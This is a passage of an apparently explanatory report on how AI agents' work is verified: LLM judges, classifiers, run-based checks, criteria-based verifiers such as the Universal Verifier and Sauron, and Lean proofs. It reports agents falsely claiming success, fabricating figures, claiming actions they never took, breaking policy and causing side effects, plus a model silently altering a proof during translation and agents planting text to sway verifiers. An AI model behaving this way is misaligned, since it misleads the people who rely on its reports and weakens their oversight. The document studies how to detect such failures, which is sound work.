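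The most precise of the 12 judges, GPT-4o, reached only 69.8% precision, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. But precision also depends on how often the agents fail, and these agents failed most of their tasks. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, reanalysed the data and found that GPT-4o passed only 5% to 18% of failed runs, depending on the agent. It therefore caught most failures, but releasing everything it passed would still have let through a lot of bad work.

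### Passing work when no fault is visible

Confident wording seems to make little difference when judges assess code. Li gave three newer judges patches from 21 agents and randomly varied whether they received the patch alone, with the agent's own final message, or with that agent's message about a different issue. Adding the agent's own message changed the share of failed patches that the judges accepted by -1.5, -0.5 and +0.6 percentage points. None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero, and average increases of more than about 3.5 points are unlikely.

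The judges accepted many failed patches without reading any message. The table gives error rates for two of the judges, on patches from 35 coding agents and on conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The error rates for patches are medians across the agents.

| Judge | Failed patches accepted | Good patches rejected | Failed conversations accepted | Good conversations rejected |
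|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 13% | 57% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 22% | 7% | 79% |

Some of the patches may have failed only because the tests were too strict. Li had a sample of the failed patches that most judges had accepted reviewed by another model, which disputed the test result for 23% of them. Allowing for such errors lowered the judges' average false positive rates by only two to four percentage points.

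Judges seem to pass work by default when they find nothing wrong with it. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini judged 2,160 airline and retail runs and passed 92% of the 1,007 that failed the benchmark's own check. Human labels on a sample of 120 runs gave a similar result. They imply that about 43% of all runs failed and that the judge wrongly passed about 40% of all runs, or more than nine in ten failures.

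When Im's judge assessed a run twice, it gave the same verdict 98% of the time, so repeating the assessment would rarely have exposed a mistake. The judge normally read shortened transcripts, but giving it the full text made almost no difference. This makes it less likely that cuts to tool results explain Advani's findings.

In 11 of the labelled runs, the agent made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that didn't qualify. The changes took place, so the claims weren't false. The judge passed all 11 runs, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed six. When Sol also received the policy document, it caught all 11 but rejected most of the correct runs.

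In Li's test, GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of good conversations, which fits this pattern because that judge also had the policy. Under the policy, agents could not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. One of the two agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of its explanations for rejecting that agent's successful conversations. The benchmark checks only the final database, so it counted these rejections as errors.

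Some of these rejections may have been justified, because a conversation that broke the rule could count as a corrupt success. But a team that only wanted to know whether a refund had gone through would have gotten the wrong answer. When a prompt contains only one question about success, the judge has to decide how much such a rule matters.

### A classifier that counts words

Advani's alternative to a model judge is a small text classifier. It counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and learns from labelled runs which ones accompany false success. It takes about a millisecond per run, while a model judge takes about four seconds. On tasks that weren't in its training data, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best judge. A fine-tuned language model with 184 million parameters did no better than the word counts.

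Advani then considers a team that can review only the most suspicious 10% of runs. With that limit, the classifier found 72% of false successes, and the best judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms.

The comparison is unfair to the judge, because the two figures come from sets with very different shares of false successes. Those shares follow from the published results:

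$$\text{share of false successes} = \frac{\text{flag rate} \times \text{precision}}{\text{share found}}$$

For the classifier, this gives a false-success share of 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7% of runs. For the judge, whose precision was 58%, the share is 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%. If 45% of runs are false successes, a team that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of them, even if every flag is right. The judge's 13% recall is still poor, but the classifier wasn't five times as good. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so the classifier's 0.83 and the judge's 0.64 are a better comparison.

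Even the AUROC of 0.83 may overstate what the classifier learned. Telecom runs made up 44% of the true successes but only about 2% of the false ones (15 of 616). If the test data had the same proportions, a classifier that recognised only telecom vocabulary would score about 0.71. Advani also trained the classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, and vice versa, which removes this shortcut. The average AUROC fell to 0.67, or 0.70 with a simpler statistical model. The simpler model rose to 0.83 with 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, so a team would need to label some of its own runs first.

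Rewording alone can also change the classifier's verdict. When GPT-4o rewrote the 50 honest failures to report success, the classifier correctly changed its verdict to false success in ten of them. The other 40 are more concerning, because the classifier seems to have missed most of the false successes that the rewriting created. It may have learned the usual phrasing of real agents, in which case it may work less well when a new model words its reports differently.

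### What could overturn the conclusion

The tau2-bench labels depend partly on wording, but this is unlikely to overturn the result for judges. The database determined which runs had failed, and a judge also passed most failures when checked against Im's human labels. The labels are a bigger problem for the classifier, because some phrases that defined false success were also among its strongest signals. Removing its 30 strongest signals lowered its AUROC by only 0.001, but Advani ran that check with the same tasks in training and test data, so the classifier could still have recognised tasks that agents often fail.

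Stronger judges could score above the 0.65 ceiling. In Li's τ-bench test, Claude Opus 5.5 misjudged 28% of the failed conversations and 25% of the successful ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74. But those conversations came from 2024 agents, and the failures included honest ones, which are easier to spot than false successes. Rerunning Advani's sample with current models as judges would show how much of the improvement carries over to false successes.

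Better models haven't solved the problem for code, since Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers performed near chance. Li also found that judges accepted a larger share of failed patches from stronger coding agents. When the 35 agents were compared on the same issues, the rank correlation between success rate and false acceptance rate averaged 0.82. A judge that works well on today's producer may therefore miss a larger share of failures after the producer is upgraded.

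Giving judges better evidence is the change most likely to overturn this conclusion. Advani's judges could read the record of a run but couldn't query the environment. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for judges that saw screenshots from phone tasks. On 931 runs labelled by people, 53% of them successful, the best judge was right 90.9% of the time. It used a simple prompt with up to 48 screenshots and none of the agent's reasoning. A phone's screen often shows the setting or message that the task was supposed to change, so the judge needs the agent's account less. Adding the agent's reasoning to a version with three screenshots improved one judge by 1.7 points and made no difference to another, so an agent's words don't always mislead a judge that can also see the result.

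*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested access more directly by comparing the same models with and without tools for inspecting files, databases, office documents and the web. It measured F1, which combines precision, the share of passed work that is good, with the share of good work that the judge passes. Access raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. A judge that passed everything would score about 67 if half the work were good. The gain ranged from 31 points for GPT-5 mini on presentation files to less than two on one type of database, so a judge with access still has to look in the right place and interpret what it finds.

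## How is a verifier built to check results and not claims?

The most reliable way to check a result is to inspect the system the agent worked on and test the agent's report against it. For a refund, the verifier looks up the entry in the payment system. For a program, it builds a fresh copy and runs it. For a website, it clicks through the finished pages, as Anthropic's evaluator did. These direct checks are possible when someone can say in advance what a correct result looks like. For other work, the verifier needs written criteria and must find evidence for each one.

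### Running the finished system

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes direct checks for 51 tasks in which agents set up software from published research. The agent gets a paper, its code and a bare virtual machine, and has to install whatever the code needs to run one of the paper's experiments. The papers date from 2008 to 2025, so some of the older code no longer works with current compilers and libraries. The agent also writes a short file in which it describes the setup and reports whether it succeeded.

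When the agent stops, a hidden verifier runs a short version of the experiment on the same machine. Its first layer searches the logs for general failures, such as missing packages, compile errors, crashes and exhausted memory. If it finds none, a second layer checks for the results this particular experiment should produce, such as certain output files or a running service.

The researchers first tested the verifier on working setups. They built one by hand for each of the 51 tasks and wrote a script to recreate it on a clean machine. The verifier passed all 51. This shows that at least one correct setup can pass each task's test, but not that the verifier accepts every other valid setup or rejects every broken one.

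Five models made 255 attempts, of which 181 failed. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 51% of the tasks. The first layer of checks caught 82 of the failures, and only the second layer caught the other 99. A verifier that looked only for error messages would therefore have passed more than half of the failed setups.

In 102 of the failed attempts, the agent chose to stop, and in 60 of those it reported success. Most of the agents that stopped too early had run a meaningful check, but it was weaker than the verifier's or tested the wrong thing. One task used AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models with little compute. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the AdaLoRA library, ran a test on a toy model that passed, and reported success. The verifier then ran the paper's training script, cut down to 64 examples and three training steps. The script crashed because it needed a package that the agent's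 toy test had not used.

A check like this is quick to run, but Wang and colleagues had to write and test a separate one for each task. It shows only that the experiment runs, since three training steps can't confirm the paper's findings.

### Criteria written before anyone sees the run

Many web tasks can't be checked by rerunning a script, because the website belongs to another company, its prices and stock change, and the request may leave details open. Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, built the Universal Verifier for such tasks. It relies on screenshots from the run, which show the pages themselves rather than the agent's description of them.

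In the verifier's first step, a model writes a list of criteria from the user's request alone. In an early version, a single model call wrote the criteria and scored the run. That call tended to write lenient criteria that the agent had already met, so the researchers separated the two steps.

Models also add requirements the user never stated. In one task, the user asked for a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. Under the old criteria, the run lost points for a missing ticket price, event link and Spotify links, and failed with 5 out of 9. Without the invented requirements, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

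Another rule prevents the verifier from penalising the same mistake twice. One agent had to report the net worth of the NSYNC or Backstreet Boys member with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. The verifier took off points for the wrong choice, but took off no more when the agent then looked up Timberlake's net worth.

Some criteria apply only under certain conditions, so the verifier leaves them out of the process score when the condition isn't met:

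$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\text{points earned on the criteria that apply}}{\text{points available on the criteria that apply}}$$

For example, a user asked what a window seat would cost on direct flights between Singapore and Langkawi, and asked to be told if there were no flights. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for the search, 7 of 7 for establishing that flights existed and 1 of 4 for the seat price, for a total of 10/13, or about 0.77. If there had been no flights, the seat-price criterion would not have counted and the score would have been 9/9.

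#### Matching evidence to each criterion

Next, a model rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and the verifier keeps the few most relevant per criterion. Some older verifiers send all the screenshots to the model at once, which can make the important one hard to notice. Others send only the last few, which may leave out the important one.

The verifier scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's recorded actions and then with the screenshots. If the recorded actions and the screenshots conflict, the screenshots take precedence. For example, one agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. A claim with no basis in the screenshots also counts as a fabrication, however plausible it sounds. The verifier allows some conclusions from absence, so an agent may report that a business has no online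 booking if none of its pages shows any.

A separate pass looks for side effects the user didn't request, because criteria written from the request can't list them all. For example, a user asked an agent to compare two shops' delivery times for a vehicle part, and the agent put the part in a shopping cart. A side effect like this lowers the process score in proportion to its seriousness and almost always makes the outcome a failure.

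The verifier then decides whether the user's goal was reached and records where each failure occurred. In total, it made 65 model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

#### One shopping task

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to find the face wash that GQ or Men's Health rates best for men and buy it on Amazon. The verifier turns this into three criteria. The agent has to identify the product from one of the magazines, find it on Amazon, and go through the purchase up to, but not past, the *critical point*, the step it may not take without the user's permission. A run that completed the order would lose points under the third criterion, even though the user wrote "buy".

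The verifier rated each screenshot's relevance from 0 to 10. For the magazine criterion, the ninth and tenth screenshots got the highest ratings, 9 and 10. For the purchase criterion, the last screenshot got a 10. A verifier that looked only at the end of the run would have seen the purchase page but not the article that named the product.

The agent also lost a point because the screenshots showed that it had misspelled the brand "Cardon" as "Caron" in its notes. A judge reading only the notes could not have noticed the error.

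If the face wash had been out of stock and the agent had said so, it would have kept its process points but failed on the outcome, like the agent stopped by a login page in the earlier example.

### How often the Universal Verifier is wrong

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two older ones, WebVoyager and WebJudge. They used 140 runs labelled by their own annotators and another 106 labelled by annotators from the company Browserbase. The table shows how well each verifier judged whether the user's goal was reached.

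| Verifier and its model | False positive rate, internal / external | False negative rate, internal / external | Kappa, internal / external |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
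| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

The newer model made both older verifiers stricter, and WebJudge's kappa even fell on the internal set. Since all three verifiers could use GPT-5.2, most of the Universal Verifier's advantage must come from its design. The tradeoff for its low false positive rate is that it rejects almost a third of good runs.

The internal results are probably too favourable, because the researchers developed the verifier on the same 140 runs over 32 experiments. The external set is a fairer test of the design, but its labels have a different problem.

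#### Labels that changed after the verdict

Two annotators judged most of the external runs without seeing the verifier's verdict, then read its reasoning and said whether they agreed. They changed 34 of their outcome judgments (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. The external figures in the table use the revised labels. Against the original labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39 and its false negative rate was 62%.

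The annotators' agreement with one another hardly changed (kappa 0.57 before they saw the verifier's verdicts and 0.53 afterwards), so the verifier's agreement with them reached that level only after they had read its reasoning.

The verifier may have pointed out real mistakes, or the annotators may have deferred to it. One annotator described several real mistakes. In one, an agent listed services at some UPS locations that didn't appear in any screenshot, and the annotator accepted the list because the services sounded normal. In another, an agent chose a used Porsche as the cheapest match while a cheaper one was still visible in the results. The researchers could have measured how much the annotators deferred by showing them some deliberately wrong verdicts.

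#### What a pass is worth

Even when a verifier has a low false positive rate, many of its passes can be wrong if most runs fail. The published rates for the external set imply that about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded. At those rates, the verifier would pass about 12 of the successful runs and 7 of the 89 failed ones, so more than a third of the runs it passed would be failures. On the internal set, where more than half of the runs succeeded, nearly every pass was correct. Both sets came from one small agent, Fara-7B, and a stronger agent could change both the error rates and the share of runs that succeed.

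The choice of verifier also affects how capable an agent appears. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original verifier gave Fara-7B a success rate of 75%, and the Universal Verifier gave it 38%. For a GPT-5 agent, the figures were 91% and 71%. The true rates probably lie in between, because the original verifier passes too much failed work and the Universal Verifier rejects too much good work.

#### How much of the design can an agent find?

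The researchers also had Claude Code try to design the verifier. They removed about 2,000 lines of instructions to the models and left the surrounding program in place. Claude Code reached about 70% of the human expert's level of agreement with the labels in 5% of the time the expert took. It mostly adjusted thresholds or added rules for individual cases. The largest gains came from more general rules that the expert found, such as separating minor complaints from failures that matter to the user. Claude Code could still improve the verifier when it started from the expert's finished version.

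### Why it does better than judges that read transcripts

The judges that performed near chance in Advani's study read the agent's words and the tool results. The Universal Verifier has to answer specific questions about evidence that the agent didn't write. If an agent says it applied a search filter, a screenshot can show that the filter is off, and the verifier is less likely to overlook this if a criterion names the filter.

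Access to screenshots probably explains some of the advantage, as the good results on phone tasks suggest, but not all of it. WebVoyager's verifier also uses them, and with GPT-5.2 its agreement with the labels was still well below the Universal Verifier's. The criteria and repeated scoring therefore seem to help with web tasks. The comparison doesn't show how much each part contributes, because the two systems differ in several ways.

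Rosset and colleagues' results can't be compared directly with Advani's. Web tasks leave visible traces on the page, whereas a customer-service agent may omit a required action. Advani's failure labels came from a database, while Rosset and colleagues used people's judgments of the runs. The models in the customer-service runs were also much stronger than Fara-7B, so their failures may be harder to spot. To separate these effects, someone would have to run both kinds of verifier on the same tasks.

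Tool results and screenshots can't show that a shop's system later dropped an order, so a verifier should also query the order record when it can.

### When the end state is right but the procedure was not

A database query can't detect a corrupt success, such as the kettle refund for which the agent never confirmed who was asking. Cao and colleagues measured how common such successes are on τ-bench, with three models handling airline and retail requests. They started with runs that the benchmark had counted as successful and applied six further checks:

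- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did it state the policy correctly?
- Did it do what it said it had done?
- Did it report the data correctly?
- Did it respect the user's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the user's direct questions?

A success that failed any of these checks was a corrupt success. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model and domain | Right end state | Right end state and all six checks passed | Share of successes that were corrupt |
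|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral reached the right end state more often than Kimi but passed all the checks less often. They also made the agents look less dependable. GPT-5 reached the right end state in all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks, but it also passed every check each time on only 24%.

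GPT-5 was the judge for these checks as well as one of the agents. The researchers reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. They didn't review the runs that the judge had cleared, so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher.

A single percentage doesn't show how much violations differ in severity. Misstated policies made up 48% of Kimi's violations in the airline domain, and some of these would need only a corrected message. GPT-5's most common violations, at 35%, were actions that broke the policy, and those may be impossible to undo. GPT-5 also sometimes told a customer that it would make a change and then never called the tool. Cao and colleagues note that their pass-or-fail rule treats all violations alike and suggest weighting them by risk.

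*Willful Disobedience* (2026) shows why such weights are needed. It examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, got a perfect score on tau2-bench, and found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%). But the rule Claude often broke was the one from Li's test against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. A customer would probably not notice this violation. The people who write the criteria therefore have to decide which violations should block release.

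### When the test is wrong

A verifier can look at the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict if its test is faulty. In a manual review, Cao and colleagues found several such faults in τ-bench. Some task definitions left out legitimate ways to help the customer. In some cases, a run that used one of these alternatives passed a check written in ordinary language but failed the database check.

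The simulated customer also sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not carry it out. Some of these runs counted as successes by accident.

Human labels can be wrong too. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 web-agent runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successful, and judged eight of them to be failures. In one, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a mobile screenshot. Some of these disagreements may reflect different standards, since the reviewers applied their own guidelines.

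OpenAI's 2026 audits also found faulty tests in two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. METR's review by maintainers showed that tests can be too lenient as well.

Running a test on work known to be good, as Wang and colleagues did, can show that the test is too strict, but finding out whether it is too lenient requires work known to be bad. The developers of a more recent verifier created such work by deliberately introducing faults.

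### Requiring evidence for the verifier's own findings

A verifier can also make claims that its evidence doesn't support, as one judge did about the box of cereal. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, October 2026) describes a verifier called Sauron that checks its own findings before it uses them. Most of the researchers work at the AI data company Scale AI.

In Sauron, a model called the *investigator* searches the trajectory and the environment state with small queries. It has to submit each finding in this form:

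$$a = (x, t, \ell)$$

Here $x$ is the claim, $t$ is the type of evidence and $\ell$ is the exact location of the evidence. A separate step opens that location and checks the claim. A program can compare exact values. If the claim needs interpretation, a model checks it and sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence it. Sauron returns each rejected claim to the investigator with the reason, and accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it. If the investigator runs out of budget before deciding a criterion, Sauron marks it as unmet.

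In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replies only that the report is done. The saved report gives $1,147 for purchases from Amazon, but the account data in the trajectory gives $1,832.48. Sauron reads both and marks the criterion for that figure as unmet. It also rejects a claim that the agent emailed the report, because it can't retrieve the source cited for that claim.

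Sauron saves the evidence for each verdict in what the paper calls a receipt, so a person can see how the verifier reached it. The receipt isn't a signed record from the bank or email service, so it can't prove more than the underlying data does.

#### Results on ordinary tasks

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had carried out, with human labels for 2,586 criteria. They scored Sauron and older verifiers by F1 for finding unmet criteria. With GPT-5.6 Sol as its model, Sauron scored 0.96, and the best older verifier, Gandalf, scored 0.92. Sauron cost about $3 per task, 23% less than Gandalf. It also had the highest score with each of the seven other models tested.

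Sauron passed 21 of the roughly 780 unmet criteria and rejected 44 of the roughly 1,800 that were met. Both error rates are between 2% and 3%, but they are per criterion. An average task has 26 criteria, so a gate that requires all of them has many chances to hold back good work by mistake.

#### Results on planted and real faults

The researchers also made 637 pairs of cases, each with a faulty version and a clean one. They created the faults by, for example, removing a successful action from the trajectory or adding a claim about an action the agent never took. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Gandalf normally receives only the final state and the agent's response. When it was also given the full trajectory, it detected 74% of the faults and raised false alarms on 7% of the clean versions.

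The difference was especially large when a tool reported a change that was missing from the final state, like the refund that the payment system later dropped. Sauron got all of these cases right because it compared the trajectory with the state. Even with the trajectory, Gandalf flagged more clean versions than faulty ones.

Sauron did worst at detecting actions taken in the wrong order. Its detection rate minus its false alarm rate was 0.69 for these cases, while a simpler judge that received the whole trajectory scored a perfect 1.00.

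A team would probably see a figure lower than 97% in ordinary use, because each case came with a single criterion aimed at the planted fault. Checking whether a particular email was sent is much easier than working out, without being told, that the email matters.

Sauron did less well on real errors in TRAIL, a collection of 148 agent runs in which people have marked the errors and their locations. On the general-assistant tasks, it found 73% of the marked locations, compared with 55% for the best alternative. On the coding tasks, it found 43%, and it got both the location and the type of error right for only 10%. It still did better than the alternatives, but at about twice the cost. In this test, Sauron had only the recorded runs and couldn't inspect the environments.

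#### Where the gain comes from

The researchers also removed parts of Sauron to see which ones mattered. On a mixed set of 860 decisions, removing access to the trajectory lowered its F1 by 0.15, while removing the checks on the investigator's claims lowered it by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Most of the gain therefore came from access to the trajectory. A team might still pay for the claim checks when a wrong verdict would be expensive.

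These tests don't show how well Sauron would work against a producer trained to get past it. An agent can still mislead Sauron's model-based checks by writing text into a file to influence the verdict. The ordinary tasks and planted faults also came from one agent doing one kind of work.

Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 criteria on which Sauron disagreed with the human labels in the 100 ordinary tasks. In 62 of them, the dispute was about what the criterion meant rather than about finding the evidence. In 48 cases, Sauron had read the criterion more strictly than the annotators. One criterion required a report to give the next billing date as May 22, 2026. The report said "May 22", which the annotators accepted and Sauron rejected because the year was missing.

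## What can a machine-checked proof settle?

A machine-checked proof can settle whether a precisely stated theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, but not whether the theorem is the one people wanted or whether the paper published with the proof is correct.

A *proof assistant* requires the theorem to be written in a formal language with exact rules, so the check leaves no room for disputes like the ones over Sauron's criteria. Any disagreement comes earlier, when someone decides how to write the theorem in that language.

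### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Lean, a proof assistant with a large shared library called Mathlib. The library defines objects such as the real numbers and contains proofs of many standard theorems.

To prove something in Lean, someone first writes the statement. A person or a model then writes the proof, often with *tactics*, small programs that fill in routine steps. Lean expands the proof into a complete chain of elementary steps, and a program called the *kernel* checks that each one follows from the rules. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so confident wording can't influence it. It also rejects any wrong step that a faulty tactic produces.

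A rejection is less informative than a pass. It shows that this proof has a gap, but the theorem may still be true.

Readers still have to trust Lean's kernel and the computer it runs on, though they can also check the proof with a separately written checker. They also have to accept Lean's few standard axioms, which most mathematicians already use. Usually the greater risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the claim it was meant to express.

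### True statements that mislead

Lean accepts both of these theorems:

```lean
theorem example_a (n : ℕ) (h1 : n < 3) (h2 : 5 < n) : n = 100 := by omega
theorem example_b : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

According to `example_a`, every natural number that is below 3 and above 5 equals 100. These assumptions contradict each other, so any conclusion follows from them. The contradiction is easy to see in one line, but in a research project an assumption may conflict with a definition thousands of lines away. A reviewer can test for this by looking for an object that satisfies all the assumptions.

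According to the theorem `example_b`, some real number $x$ has $1/x = 0$. In ordinary mathematics this is false, because $1/0$ has no value. Mathlib sets $1/0$ to 0 so that division always returns a number, which makes the theorem true for $x = 0$. The convention is harmless to people who know about it, but a formal version of an open problem could be trivial if it doesn't exclude zero.

A reviewer therefore has four things to inspect, and none of them requires reading the whole proof.

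| What to inspect | What can go wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | It is weaker than the original problem, or its assumptions conflict | Compare it with the published problem, condition by condition |
| Definitions | A familiar name stands for an unfamiliar object | Read every definition the statement depends on and try it on known examples |
| Axioms | The author has assumed the hard part | Have Lean list the axioms behind the theorem |
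| Unfinished steps | The keyword `sorry` makes Lean accept a step without proof | Look for `sorry` in the same list, where it appears as an extra axiom |

OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten research results in August 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the code contained no `sorry`, but this check covers only the last row of the table.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, received a fuller inspection. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The formal proof has about 17 million lines. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib certified it within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and separate checkers then validated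 the proof.

This case was unusually favourable because Mathlib already contained a statement of the problem, so nobody had to work out from Alpöge's code what he had proved. He also announced a proof of a more general hypothesis, which the certificate does not cover. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven "Millennium Prize" problems, including this one, had not decided whether to award the prize.

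### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Another Millennium problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the velocity becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, on 8 September 2026, that an internal system had proved that singularities can occur. It published a paper and a Lean proof together. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and reached a solution after 88 hours. The Lean version took another 17 hours.

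It would be natural to conclude that Lean had checked the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why that doesn't follow, starting with a much smaller theorem:

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

The theorem is true because $p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1)$ and neither factor is negative when $x \ge -1$. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked the model to write that argument in Lean. The wrong factorisation gives −1 at $x = 0$, where the true value is 1. Astra instead returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. Someone who saw only that the code had passed Lean's check might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

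#### Two mismatches

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its code and found two places where they differ. One is an estimate that the proof needs along the way:

$$\text{Paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

Here $N$ differentiates a function in a fixed direction, and $N^{-1}$ reverses that operation. The $C^r$ norm is the largest value that a function or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ reaches, and $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. The paper claims that four extra derivatives of $F$ are enough to bound the result, but the Lean code uses five, so it doesn't prove the paper's claim.

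The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. In the paper, the bound depends on the size of the difference between two velocity fields. In the Lean version, it also depends on how steeply that difference changes, and its proof uses a different argument.

Both mismatches could arise unintentionally. When a model translates a proof, it revises the code until Lean accepts it, but Lean never compares the code with the paper. If the written argument has a gap, the model can succeed only by finding another argument.

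Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper needs the same expert review as any other, though they don't claim that it is wrong. They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent specialists from comparing one paper with its code. However, the researchers found even two such comparisons slow.

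The final theorem looks much more reliable than the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Institute was more cautious in the autumn, calling the problem "apparently" solved and saying the proof still needed review.

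Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a separate Navier–Stokes paper on the day of the Riemann announcement. They claim that a singularity can form without an outside force on the fluid, whereas OpenAI's solution includes such a force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) notes that their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. Outsiders therefore could not finish checking the proof.

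#### Checking the statement before publishing the code

On 26 October OpenAI made its next Millennium claim, announcing that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. This time it kept the proof private while five outside physicists assessed it. On 10 November they said they were satisfied that the Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

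The committee checked the part that Lean can't. But HeadTopics' *OpenAI's 'shepherds' affirm blockbuster physics result* reports that OpenAI had convened the committee and that its members used OpenAI's own Astra to help them understand the code. If Astra had the same misunderstanding as the model that wrote the code, it could have misled the committee in the same way. The code is now public, so other specialists can check the statement without Astra.

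### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It grouped them into 372 families of related results, drawn from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of the 372 results, or about 156, had a complete Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third, perhaps because it counts manuscripts or uses a different version of the collection.

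OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could have problems. It promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports. The warning described the work more fairly than a claim that everything was proved would have, but it left readers to find the problems.

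#### Errors within a day

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims, assumptions and a citation.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a Scientific American report that the withdrawals came after experts found the error. If the audit found it, OpenAI could have run the same audit before publication.

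Lean's kernel rejects sign errors, so a faithful translation into Lean would have exposed this error. But an unfaithful translation might have corrected the sign without noting the change, as Astra did with the polynomial, and left the mistake in the paper.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have reduced the risk of false theorems, though people would still have needed to check the statements. Leech and colleagues wrote that, by 10 October, no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

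#### What outsiders could confirm

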